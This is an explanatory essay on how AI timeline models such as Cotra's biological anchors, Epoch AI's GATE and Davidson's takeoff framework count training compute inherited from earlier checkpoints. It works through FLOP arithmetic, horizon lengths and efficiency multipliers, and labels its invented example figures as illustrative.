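# How AI timeline models count compute inherited from earlier training runs

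## What inherited compute is and four ways to count it

Compute-based timeline models are forecasts of when developers will be able to build some very capable kind of AI. Forecasters compare the amount of computation needed to train such a system with the amount a developer could afford to put into training in a given year. They measure both in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition, while FLOP/s measures a machine's speed. The totals are so large that people write them in powers of ten, so 1e26 FLOP means a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on one of these forecasts, gives about 1e23 FLOP for the training of GPT-3, the most advanced AI model of 2020.

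Inherited compute is the part of a model's training compute that comes from an earlier training run. Developers often start with an existing model, their own or another company's, and train it further. Whether to count the earlier compute is mostly a bookkeeping question, but the choice can change a compute figure by a factor of ten or more, and forecasters use such figures on both sides of their comparison.

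### How training proceeds in stages

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns input text into output. Training adjusts these numbers, and training compute is the total FLOP this takes. The first and usually largest stage is pretraining, which produces a base model. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across trillions of tokens of general text, and the training program corrects the weights after each batch.

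Everything after that is post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the behaviour the developer wants, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training program shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, described how a developer might automate customer service calls. The developer would first train a model on internet text until it wrote sensible English, then fine-tune it on transcripts of recorded calls, then improve it by RL on ratings of its service. She expected that learning to write English that makes even vague sense would be a significant fraction of the work of training the whole model. A developer of a quite different product could reuse that part of the training.

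Reuse is possible because a developer can save the weights at any point in training. The saved file is called a checkpoint, and several training runs can continue from the same one. The code-editor company Cursor reused weights this way for its coding model Composer 2. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the team started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, continued its pretraining on mostly code, and then applied RL. The team also trained some extra layers on top of a checkpoint from the middle of the continued pretraining run.

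Developers rarely count operations one by one and instead estimate the total. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives the usual estimate for pretraining as about 6 × N × T FLOP, where N is the number of parameters active for each token and T is the number of tokens. For each parameter, running a token forwards through the model takes 2 operations (one multiplication and one addition), and correcting the weights takes the other 4. RL takes more compute per token because the model first has to generate its attempts. Generation adds 2 operations per parameter, and many setups add another 2 to compare the model with a frozen reference copy, for a total of 10 × N × T, or 8 × N × T without the reference copy.

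The invented example used below is a base model with 500 billion active parameters, pretrained on 33 trillion tokens of text. By the rule above, pretraining took 1e26 FLOP. The developer then runs an RL stage of 1e25 FLOP, a tenth of the pretraining compute. That is enough for about 2 trillion tokens of attempts with a reference copy, or 2.5 trillion without one. Real models can look very different, and only the two totals, 1e26 and 1e25, matter below.

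### The requirement and the supply

Forecasters turned to training compute partly because of a gap in older predictions. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), an interview about her alternative, Cotra recounts that forecasters in the 1990s, such as Ray Kurzweil, asked when a computer as powerful as the human brain would become cheap. She objected that they underestimated how much it would take to find the right program, even with a computer that could run it. Developers search for that program by training, so an inherited checkpoint is a part of the search that somebody has already finished.

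Cotra forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. As a proxy, she used the date when the computation to train it becomes affordable. A visual summary of her report by the research organisation Epoch AI splits the forecast into two parts. The first is the requirement, which is how much compute training would take with the architectures and algorithms of 2020. The second concerns supply, and is the probability that a developer could afford that much compute in a particular year. That probability depends on how much developers will spend, how much computation a dollar buys and how far algorithms have improved since 2020.

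Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has the same comparison as a formula. The forecast system counts as achievable in year *t* if

A × I × F > T

where I is the investment in a training run in dollars, F is the FLOP that a dollar buys, A is the efficiency multiplier (the factor by which better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the same performance) and T is the requirement. The product on the left is effective compute, physical FLOP restated in terms of the reference year's algorithms. The forecast date is the first year in which the left side exceeds the right.

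In Epoch AI's model, the largest training run of 2023 costs $61 million and a dollar buys about 4e17 FLOP, which gives roughly 2.4e25 FLOP before any credit for better algorithms. If the requirement were 1e29 FLOP, a number used here only for illustration, supply would have to grow about 4,000-fold, for example through ten times the spending, four times the computation per dollar and a hundredfold gain from algorithms. Nobody knows the actual requirement, T, so Epoch AI draws all the inputs from probability distributions many times and reports the share of draws in which the inequality holds by each year.

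The comparison works only if both sides count the same thing. The formula partly ensures this by expressing everything in terms of a single reference year's algorithms, but it has no term for which training stages to count. If a forecaster takes T to cover every stage of training, while the supply side covers only what a developer spends on one new run, the forecaster is comparing two different quantities, and the error won't show up in the calculation.

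This kind of mixture appears in ordinary charts of published models. In a chart in *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, the compute figure for the report's own model includes pretraining, fine-tuning and distillation (training on the outputs of another model) but excludes RL. The figure for another model, MiniCPM5 2B, includes only one trillion tokens from a middle stage of training, and an arrow marks the earlier pretraining it omits. The report's notes state that the stages counted differ from model to model, but someone who copied only the numbers into a spreadsheet would lose that information.

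### Four counts of the same model

There are at least four defensible answers to the question of how much compute went into a model.

New compute is the FLOP used in the latest training stage alone, which is 1e25 in the example. Somebody who already has the checkpoint needs this much compute to take the next step.

Lineage compute adds up every stage whose weights the final model inherits, which here is 1e26 plus 1e25, or 1.1e26. The two counts differ by a factor of 11, slightly more than one order of magnitude. That is small compared with Cotra's estimate of the requirement, which she told Filan spans about 22 orders of magnitude, but it is still larger than most corrections that forecasters make.

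Researchers have good reasons to want both counts. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) has one figure that plots performance against all training compute and another that subtracts the pretraining every run shared, which makes the differences between runs visible. If one developer continued from the example's base model with 1e25 FLOP of RL and another with 2e25, the second used twice as much new compute, but their lineage totals differ by only 9%.

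New compute can also exceed inherited compute. When users found that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports. By his figure, new compute was about three times the inherited compute, compared with a tenth of it in the example.

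The from-scratch equivalent, which is harder to count, is the FLOP that one fresh run would need to match the model's performance using a stated set of algorithms. In Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023), Matthew Barnett uses nearly the same quantity, which he calls adjusted compute. He divides it by the actual compute of the new run, and a ratio above 1 means that reusing the old model helped.

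Records of past compute use don't contain the from-scratch equivalent, but they do limit it for the original methods. Repeating both stages with the same methods and data should produce about the same model, so the from-scratch equivalent with those methods is at most around 1.1e26. With other methods it can be much lower or higher, as two examples with made-up multipliers show. If pretraining has since become four times as efficient, reproducing the base model would now take 2.5e25, and the total with an unchanged RL stage would be 3.5e25. If the stated methods include only pretraining, and the RL stage improved the model as much as a fivefold larger pretraining run would have, the figure is 5e26. The second case matters particularly for forecasting, because a timeline model with a 2020 reference year has to express later training techniques in terms of what developers could do in 2020.

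Barnett also points out that reusing old weights means keeping their architecture, which may learn more slowly than a new one, so an inherited FLOP may be worth less than a fresh one. In the worst case, reuse yields no benefit. To measure the benefit, researchers can train a series of models from scratch with the stated methods at different compute budgets, plot their scores against compute, and find where the curve reaches the score of the model that reused a checkpoint. Few can afford to do this at 1e26 FLOP, so in practice researchers extrapolate from smaller runs.

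Programme compute is lineage compute plus the experiments, failed runs and other research computation that led to the model. It measures the compute used to discover how to make the model, as well as to train it. For example, to test whether continued pretraining on code would improve performance after RL, the Composer 2 team tried its recipe on a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, at three levels of compute. None of those weights went into Composer 2, so the FLOP used in these tests are outside its lineage but count towards its programme compute. Distillation is a borderline case. A student model learns from a teacher's outputs without inheriting the teacher's weights, so by the definition used here the teacher's training is not in the lineage and can count only as programme compute.

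| Count | What goes into it | Question it answers | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New compute | The latest training stage alone | What does the next step cost? | 1e25 FLOP |
| Lineage compute | Every stage whose weights the final model inherits | How much training lies behind these weights? | 1.1e26 FLOP |
| From-scratch equivalent | One fresh run to the same performance, with stated algorithms | What would rebuilding it cost? | Unknown without measurement |
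| Programme compute | Lineage compute plus experiments, failed runs and other research | What did discovering it cost? | At least 1.1e26 FLOP |

Loose phrasing makes it unclear which count someone means. Cursor announced in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it was training a larger model from scratch with "10x more total compute". The new model inherits no compute, so its new compute and lineage compute are equal, but the phrase doesn't specify the baseline model or which count of its compute to multiply by ten. If the baseline were the model in the example, the new model's total would be 1e26 using the baseline's new compute, or 1.1e27 using its lineage compute.

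### Why a sunk cost still matters to a forecast

An economist might object that compute already used is sunk and that nobody should count it. This is right for the developer's own decision. Someone who holds the 1e26 checkpoint and is considering the RL stage should compare the benefits of that stage with the 1e25 of compute it would use, because the 1e26 is gone either way.

A forecaster, by contrast, wants to know what developers can build, which depends partly on whether they have the checkpoint. Suppose two developers can each use 3e25 FLOP this year. The one with the checkpoint can produce the example model three times. The one without it would need the from-scratch equivalent, which is about 1.1e26 FLOP with the original methods, or nearly four times what it has available. A forecast that recorded only the 3e25 FLOP would miss this difference.

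Whether compute is sunk also depends on the date. Before anyone trained the base model, none of the 1.1e26 FLOP was sunk. Similarly, some of the checkpoints that a future system will descend from may exist today and others may not, so forecasters have to say which ones they assume will be available, and to whom. Ownership matters because the developer who benefits from a training run may not be the one who supplied the compute. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 and released it openly, so Cursor never had to supply the pretraining compute, although that compute is part of Composer 2's lineage.

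Estimates of the compute a task requires need the same care. If a forecaster sees that the example model can do some valuable task and records the requirement as 1e25 FLOP, that figure is correct only for developers who already have the base checkpoint or one as good. Adding up lineage compute across models can also count the same training run more than once. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2, so a sum of the two models' lineage compute would include Moonshot's pretraining twice. If the example's base model had two descendants, each with its own RL stage of 1e25 FLOP, their lineage figures would sum to 2.2e26 FLOP, although the chips performed only 1.2e26.

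## How biological anchors treats pretraining and fine-tuning

Cotra's 2020 framework, which forecasters usually call biological anchors, has no separate entry for an inherited base model. She estimates the compute needed to train a transformative model as a single total that includes pretraining and fine-tuning. A developer who already had the base model could skip part of that total. That share could range from almost none to nearly all of it, depending mostly on the effective horizon length, which Cotra names as her biggest source of uncertainty.

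### The formula and the six anchors

For four of her six estimates, Cotra multiplies three quantities:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that much data is about three or four words. H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds. The last term is the number of horizons, or data points, the model has to train on. It grows with the number of parameters, P, and Cotra set K and α from evidence about how much data networks of different sizes need.

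Epoch AI's summary defines the effective horizon length, H, as roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. When a model predicts the next word, its prediction can be checked after that one word. If its task is to run a company for a year and nobody can judge the result sooner, each data point takes a subjective year. The model has to keep computing throughout that year, so training compute rises in proportion to H.

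Cotra applies the formula to a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumes 3e9 parameters, 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and a horizon of one hour, with K at 1,700 and α at 0.8. This gives about 6.5e10 data points of 3.6e14 FLOP each, for a total of roughly 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at her price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar. With a horizon of one second, training the same model would take 1/3,600 as much compute and cost well under $100,000.

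For a transformative model, Cotra sets F (FLOP per subjective second) at around 1e16, ten times her estimate for the human brain, and P (the parameter count) at around 3e14. She splits the possible horizons into three categories and makes a separate estimate of training compute for each. The genome anchor uses the same F and a long horizon but assumes far fewer parameters, about as many as the human genome has bytes. The lifetime and evolution anchors don't use the formula and instead start from an estimate of total biological computation.

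| Anchor | Basis | Median requirement (FLOP) | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a human brain from birth to age 32 | About 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | H from 1 second to 17 minutes | About 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | 7.5e8 parameters, H from 1 to 32 years | About 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | H from 17 minutes to 12 days | About 3e34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | H from 12 days to 32 years | About 1e38 | 15% |
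| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | About 1e41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. All of the medians assume the algorithms of 2020.

### One training run with a mixture of horizons

Cotra expects H for a customer service model to be much shorter than the few minutes a support call lasts, because the horizon for learning to write sensible English is closer to one token. The right reply also tends to depend on what the customer has just said, not on how the call ends. Pretraining contributes a very large batch of data points with short horizons, fine-tuning contributes a smaller batch with horizons that may be longer, and H is the average over both.

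A transformative model might need skills with far longer horizons. GPT-3 trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every language-based job. Cotra concludes that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. She doubts that researchers can write such a learning procedure by hand, so training would have to produce it, a process called meta-learning. But a developer may have to let two models try to learn a profession for months to find out which one learns better. In natural selection, the equivalent comparison took whole generations, which probably lasted months or years for the relevant ancestors.

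Cotra also lists ways to shorten the horizon. A supervisor who knows which behaviour leads to good results later can reward it immediately, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. A model can learn short reasoning steps and chain them into long plans. Some skills carry over from small problems to large ones, as the rules of arithmetic do.

Or the long-horizon part may simply be easy to learn. Cotra imagines an agent that has to control a complicated body and can also choose to walk left or right. If it walks left for 10,000 steps it gets a reward, and otherwise it gets nothing. Moving the body takes a great deal of learning, with feedback after about one step. "Keep going left" has a horizon of 10,000 steps but is so simple that a few examples are enough. With N data points for the first skill and M for the second, the average horizon is about

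(N × 1 + M × 10^4) / (N + M)

In the numerator, N units of compute go to the short-horizon skill and 10^4 × M units to the long-horizon one. The table below applies this split to three mixtures. Its figures are arithmetic based on her formula, not results from her report. The last column assumes that a developer inherits the short-horizon part and so needs compute only for the long-horizon part.

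| Long-horizon share of data points | Average horizon in steps | Short-horizon share of compute | Total compute divided by what is left to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 101 | 1% | 1.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.01 | 99% | 101 |

In the first row, the base accounts for 99% of the data points, but inheriting it saves almost no compute. In the last row, the base uses almost all the compute. The two parts use equal compute when the long-horizon share of data points is about one divided by the ratio of the long horizon to the short one. If the long horizon is a year and the short one is a second, that share is about one data point in 32 million.

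The arithmetic assumes that every data point runs through the same network and that the inherited base is as good as the one the full run would have produced. More fundamentally, Cotra doubts whether it makes sense to assign a fraction of a network's capacity to a particular skill. She still thinks the example may be somewhat realistic. A game of DOTA takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system, with a horizon of only about 2 minutes, beat strong human players, largely because its fast combat skills made up for mediocre long-term strategy.

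Cotra had heard three views of the likely mixture for transformative AI. Some people expected short horizons to dominate. They thought a model would learn most of the concepts it needs by predicting what comes next, and would then reach human-level performance on many tasks with very little fine-tuning. Several researchers she spoke to found this plausible. If this view is right, pretraining accounts for almost all of her compute requirement, and a developer with a good enough base model has already done most of the necessary training.

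Others expected long horizons to dominate because a substantial share of the data, perhaps 1% or 10%, would be needed to teach long-horizon skills such as mastering a complex subject over months. If 1% of the data has a horizon of one year and the rest has a horizon of one second, the average horizon is about 3.7 days, and the one-second data takes about three millionths of the compute.

The remaining view is that short-horizon skills transfer only partly to longer tasks, so the number of data points falls exponentially as the horizon grows. A fraction q of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what is left goes to the next shortest, and so on. Cotra uses horizons from 1 second to 1 billion seconds and finds that the average horizon is about 4.4 years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8.

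Both results follow from ten horizon levels, each ten times as long as the one before, with all the leftover data at the top. The same calculation shows how much of the compute an inherited base would account for, which depends on q, the measure of how well skills transfer. If q is 0.8, each level has a fifth as much data as the level below but needs ten times as much compute per data point, so it takes twice the compute. Horizons of up to 100 seconds would then make up more than 99% of the data but only 0.6% of the compute. At q = 0.9, the levels take about the same compute, and above that the shorter horizons take more. At q = 0.99, horizons of up to 100 seconds take 99.9% of the compute, so a modest-looking change in how well skills transfer can move the base from a negligible share of the compute to nearly all of it.

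Cotra initially leaned towards the view that long horizons dominate but ended up very uncertain, and later evidence hasn't settled the question. In his 2026 retrospective, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, cites measurements by the research organisation METR indicating that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are increasingly able to do tasks that take hours. He concludes that the seconds-long anchor is ruled out, since these systems are not yet AGI.

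This inference is shaky, because METR measures how long a task takes a person, while H measures how much data it takes to get one useful training signal. If a model trained mostly on next-token prediction can do a task that takes hours, that is evidence that short-horizon training transfers well. But recent models also go through a lot of RL, so it's hard to tell which stage produced the ability. The split between inherited and new compute is a poor guide to the split between short and long horizons. Composer 2's inherited base, for example, supplied only about a quarter of the compute, but the new compute included continued pretraining on code, which also has a short horizon.

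### Whether evolution counts as pretraining

The lifetime and evolution anchors raise the same question about people. A newborn's brain is the product of a long history of natural selection, so anyone estimating how much computation it took to produce an adult has to decide whether to include that history.

Cotra's lifetime anchor counts compute from birth. A brain that performs 1e15 FLOP/s for 1e9 seconds, or about 32 years, performs 1e24 FLOP. Her evolution anchor counts from the earliest animals with neurons, some 600 million years ago. She assumes that about 1e21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, at 1e4 FLOP/s. Over roughly 1e16 seconds, that adds up to 1e41 FLOP. If evolution is pretraining and childhood is fine-tuning, fine-tuning takes only one part in 1e17 of the compute.

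Cotra does not think developers could match the childhood figure. One of her reasons is that babies may start with abilities, such as an intuitive grasp of faces, physics or the structure of language, that a network would need extra compute to learn. She also notes that GPT-3 needed about 100 human lifetimes' worth of data and AlphaStar, a system that plays StarCraft, needed about 10,000, although neither was close to transformative. And when people copy something from nature, the copy usually costs far more to manufacture than the original.

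For these reasons, she sets the median at 1e27 FLOP, a thousand times the childhood figure, and calls the choice somewhat arbitrary. She then rules out anything below 1e23 FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, and gives less weight to values up to 1e27. She argues that if so little compute were enough, some well-funded company would probably have built a transformative model already. These adjustments remove about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and move its median to about 1e28.

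If a transformative model needs the human ability to learn quickly, and researchers can't write that ability into the training method, the training run has to search for it as natural selection did. The compute for that search then counts towards the requirement. If existing methods already provide much of what evolution had to find, developers can leave out most of evolution's 1e41 FLOP. Cotra leans towards the second possibility because networks have learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less computation than evolution used. She estimates that AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than one second of evolutionary history.

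Another reason not to treat the evolutionary total as the compute behind an inherited checkpoint is that a checkpoint contains every weight of the model, while the human genome, at about 750 megabytes, is far too small to list the strengths of the brain's 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. A baby inherits something closer to a design and a learning procedure, with some useful starting assumptions. The 1e41 FLOP also include the brain activity of countless animals that left no descendants, so the figure is more like programme compute, which includes failed experiments, than lineage compute.

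The genome anchor is an attempt to use the size of the genome that evolution produced instead of the compute evolution took to find it. In the version Cotra finds more convincing, developers would still train an ordinary large network, and the genome would only indicate how much of the training data needs a long horizon. The genome's 7.5e8 bytes are equivalent to about one in 400,000 of the 3e14 parameters in her central estimate. If training used one data point per parameter, and that fraction of the data had a horizon of five years while the rest had a horizon of one second, the long-horizon data would take more than 99% of the compute, so inheriting a short-horizon base would still save very little.

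Cotra is sceptical of the genome anchor because mice have genomes of about the same size as ours. She calculates that if only a genome's worth of parameters mattered, a mouse-like model that learns new video games would have cost a little over $2 million to train in 2020, compared with $200 million for an ordinary network. Researchers could easily have afforded $2 million, but they had tried to build models that learn complex skills within minutes and had not succeeded, which she counts as substantial evidence against the idea.

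Critics have mostly attacked the evolution anchor. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects their objections and the size of the correction each would imply. Several critics say that Cotra counts the computation in animals' brains but omits their environment, which a developer would also have to simulate. Nuño Sempere estimates that this would take between 5e27 and at least 4e29 FLOP, which is negligible next to the anchor's 1e41. Simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules would raise the anchor to 1e60. Ege Erdil objects on anthropic grounds that people would find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved however unlikely that was, so Earth's history may understate the compute typically needed by up to six orders of magnitude. Marius Hobbhahn objects in the other direction, arguing that evolution is such an inefficient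 search method that the anchor deserves a weight of only 3%.

Ahuja and Schmidt point out that the critics often conflate the compute evolution used with the compute people would need to reproduce the result with modern methods. This is the distinction between a record of past compute and a from-scratch equivalent. A timeline forecast needs the from-scratch equivalent, and a molecular simulation of the Earth has little bearing on that figure unless developers would have to run one. Cotra also thinks developers could do better than evolution, for example by using smaller populations and cleaner tests of fitness. She still left the anchor at 1e41 FLOP, partly to allow for computation she might have missed. Ahuja and Schmidt's own upper bound, based on the energy available to living things, is about 2e40 FLOP, only a factor of five below Cotra's anchor.

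The dispute has had little effect on the forecast. The high and low anchors roughly cancel out, and Alexander reports that the results barely change if one keeps only the anchor that combines a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days.

### What the supply side counts

Cotra's compute requirement includes every training stage, so the supply side would have to include them too. Epoch AI quotes her central question, which is when the necessary computation might become "attainable for an AI development project". This wording allows for reuse, since a project could involve several runs or start from an old checkpoint.

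Cotra estimates the effective compute that a developer can buy for a new training run by multiplying three trends. The estimate doesn't include a stock of finished checkpoints. According to Epoch AI, she assumes that the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude. She also assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor. After 2025, the amount developers are willing to spend on a training run doubles every two years in her forecast until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

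The two sides match if a developer trains the whole transformative model in a single run. If the developer starts from a suitable base, the calculation counts that base twice, and the forecast comes out too late. The table of mixtures above indicates how large this error could be. With efficiency doubling every 2.5 years, Cotra's trends after 2025 imply that supply grows about 2.5-fold a year. A base that accounts for half of the compute then delays the forecast by about nine months, and one that accounts for 99% delays it by about five years.

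Only a very large base model could save that much compute. GPT-3's training compute of 1e23 FLOP is a hundred-millionth of the short-horizon median, so even on the most favourable view of pretraining, the checkpoints of 2020 provided almost none of the compute Cotra thought necessary. The base models that matter in her framework are those developers would train much closer to the forecast date.

### The assumed rate of algorithmic progress

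According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2052. Her report put the chance of its arrival at 10% by 2031 and nearly 80% by 2100. By 2026, Alexander thought the median was about twenty years too late. He attributes most of the error to one input, the rate at which better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training.

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main component. Her chief source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best-known classifier of 2012. The newest model needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system that doesn't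 exist yet, and that such a system might need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

Using Epoch AI data from a 2025 review by John Crox, Alexander puts Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress at about 30% a year and the observed rate at about 200%. Over five years, training becomes 3.7 times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times as efficient at the second. He explains that AlexNet's task was easy and researchers had already made most of the available gains on it, while there was much more room for improvement at the frontier. The observed rate is uncertain and depends on what one measures. For instance, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an already reached capability falls around 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. This fall is called catch-up progress.

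Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were much more accurate. Even so, Astral Codex Ten puts overall growth in effective compute at 10.7-fold a year, while she and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, had expected 3.6-fold. The gap between 30% and 200% annual algorithmic progress alone compounds to a factor of 11 in about three years, the same factor by which lineage compute exceeds new compute in the earlier example of a base model with an RL stage.

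Faster growth also makes the forecast date depend less on the choice of horizon. Cotra's median requirements for the short and medium horizons differ by slightly more than a factor of 1,000. Covering a 1,000-fold difference takes 5.4 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 2.9 years at 10.7-fold.

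## How effective-compute models carry earlier training forward

Later models keep Cotra's comparison between a compute requirement and a growing supply, but they also simulate the source of that growth. In these models, AI systems take over more of AI research as training runs get larger, which makes algorithms improve faster and increases the supply further. A forecaster who miscounts the training behind the current best model will therefore also misjudge how fast later research will go.

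### What effective compute measures

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains effective compute with a graph of capability against training compute. Effective compute is physical compute times the efficiency multiplier. A better method, such as filtering the training data, moves the whole curve to the left. If the curve moves by a factor of 3, a developer using the same compute reaches a capability that would have taken three times as much compute with the old method, so 1e25 physical FLOP count as 3e25 effective FLOP.

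A single multiplier is accurate only if better training methods reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, and some methods may reduce it by a much larger factor in large runs than in small ones. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which models how AI automation affects the economy, lists this as a limitation.

Forecasters also choose different reference dates. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures everything against 2020 algorithms, while in GATE the multiplier usually starts at 1 when the simulation begins. The reference date doesn't affect the forecast as long as the forecaster measures both the compute required and the compute available against the same date's algorithms.

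Which improvements the multiplier includes matters more. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start from an Epoch AI estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. They shorten the doubling time to six months because that estimate leaves out post-training enhancements. Over three years, efficiency grows about 19-fold if it doubles every 8.5 months and 64-fold if it doubles every six.

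For their own simulation they shorten the doubling time again, to three months, because they measure software differently, by the number of parallel AI workers an improvement is worth. More efficient training gives a developer more capable workers, which they think is worth more than twice as many of the old ones. In this unit, software improves about 4,000-fold in three years. A forecaster who used that figure as a multiplier on training compute would overstate supply by a factor of 64.

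### One run or a running total

Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. In his best-guess scenario, performing 20% of the tasks takes 1e32 effective FLOP of training and performing all of them takes 1e36. He calculates the effective compute available by multiplying the same three factors as Epoch AI's Direct Approach model: the efficiency multiplier (which he calls software), the FLOP that a dollar buys, and the dollars spent on the largest training run. He recalculates this product from current values at each step of the simulation, so it covers the compute of a single run and applies the current multiplier to all of it. This fits a developer who trains every new model from scratch with the latest methods. If a developer continued from last year's checkpoint, the simulation would not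 count the earlier compute unless the forecaster had added the earlier spending to the dollar figure.

The size of the largest run also determines how many tasks AI can take over, including tasks in hardware and software research. Davidson estimates that with human investment alone, crossing the 10,000-fold gap would take roughly 8 years in a simple calculation and 12 in his full model. With AI's work included, the full model gives about 5 years, and the median across many parameter combinations is about 3. Leaving inherited compute out of the largest run would therefore also leave out its effect on how much of this research AI can do.

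In *GATE*, by contrast, training compute accumulates. One equation describes the largest training run, C_T:

dC_T/dt = D(t)

D(t) is the effective compute that goes into training at time t. In effect, there is only one model, and its training never stops. The paper gives two reasons for this simplification. First, training budgets grow exponentially, so the most recent additions dominate the total and it hardly matters whether developers add compute smoothly or in separate runs. Second, developers already train in many phases, including pretraining, training on synthetic data, RL and later updates, each building on the last. The first reason holds only while budgets keep growing quickly.

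GATE's equation has no term for lost compute, so training from 2025 still counts in full in 2035, even if developers have changed architectures and thrown the old weights away. Its implicit reuse efficiency, the share of an old model's compute that still counts in the model built on it, is therefore 100%.

The paper has a different rule for chips. The effective compute that society has available each year, C, changes according to

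dC/dt = C × (dS/dt)/S − δ × C + I × H × S

S is the efficiency multiplier, δ is the rate at which chips depreciate (around 30% a year), I is investment in new chips, and H is the FLOP per year that a dollar of investment buys. The first term applies software progress to old chips as well as new ones.

If S doubles from 1 to 2, a data centre that performs 1e27 FLOP a year goes from 1e27 to 2e27 effective FLOP a year, because old chips can run new training code. A model trained with 1e27 effective FLOP before the improvement stays at 1e27. The two rules are consistent because C is capacity for future work and C_T is work already done. But both are in effective FLOP, so a reader could easily apply the rule for chips to checkpoints.

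One multiplier in GATE does apply to old training. Users can get more out of a finished model by letting it work longer on a hard task, and the authors express the benefit as

capability = C_T × ι^(1/m)

where ι is the factor by which users increase the compute for running the model and m sets the exchange rate between running and training. With a training run of 1e30 FLOP, 100 times as much compute per task and m = 2, the model performs like one trained with 1e31 FLOP. The factor of 10 applies to the whole accumulated total, including its oldest part.

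The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will automate coding and then the rest of AI research. It multiplies training compute by software efficiency at the same date. The simulated developer divides its current compute in fixed proportions among training, experiments and running AI coders. Training compute therefore depends on the current stock of chips and does not add up the compute used for past models.

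The AI Futures Project differs from Davidson and the GATE team mainly in how it sets the requirement. Davidson and the GATE team, like Cotra, based theirs on comparisons with the human brain, whereas the AI Futures Project extrapolates METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete. METR tests finished models, so its results already reflect whatever those models inherited. If lineage compute were always 1.5 times the compute the forecasters count, the same factor would be missing from both the requirement and the supply, and it would cancel out. If the ratio rose from year to year, capabilities would grow faster than the forecasters' compute figures could explain, and the forecasters would probably attribute the difference to better software.

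| Model | Training compute | Efficiency multiplier | Earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | One run, from current spending | Current | Starts again from zero |
| *GATE* | Running total | The one in force when developers added the compute | Counts in full |
| AI Futures Project | A share of current compute | Current | No separate term, but METR's results reflect it |

These accounting differences are probably not the main reason the models' dates differ. The AI Futures Project reports that Davidson's model gave 2040 for AGI with his original settings, but gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on compute and algorithms. GATE's median settings give 2034, though Epoch AI describes such outputs as conditional on the assumptions, not as its own predictions. The AI Futures Project's own median for a superhuman coder moved from 2027 or 2028 to 2032 between its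 two models, mostly because it changed how it models AI's contribution to research.

### Two ways to value a reused checkpoint

Suppose the developer in the running example pretrained the base model with 1e26 FLOP when the efficiency multiplier was 1, then ran the RL stage with 1e25 FLOP after the multiplier had risen to 3.

One rule applies today's multiplier to the whole lineage:

3 × (1e26 + 1e25) = 3.3e26 effective FLOP

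The other gives each stage the multiplier in force when the developer ran it:

1 × 1e26 + 3 × 1e25 = 1.3e26 effective FLOP

The results differ by a factor of 2.5, although the weights and the physical compute are the same.

Counting each training stage at the multiplier from when it was run is right for improvements in how much a model learns per FLOP. A better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) or cleaner data improves learning from later batches, but not from batches the base model has already trained on. GATE uses this rule, which assumes that the old training keeps its full value in the new model and that effective FLOP from different kinds of training can be added together. The second assumption is doubtful for RL, because a forecaster can infer little about how much RL has improved from a multiplier of 3 measured on pretraining.

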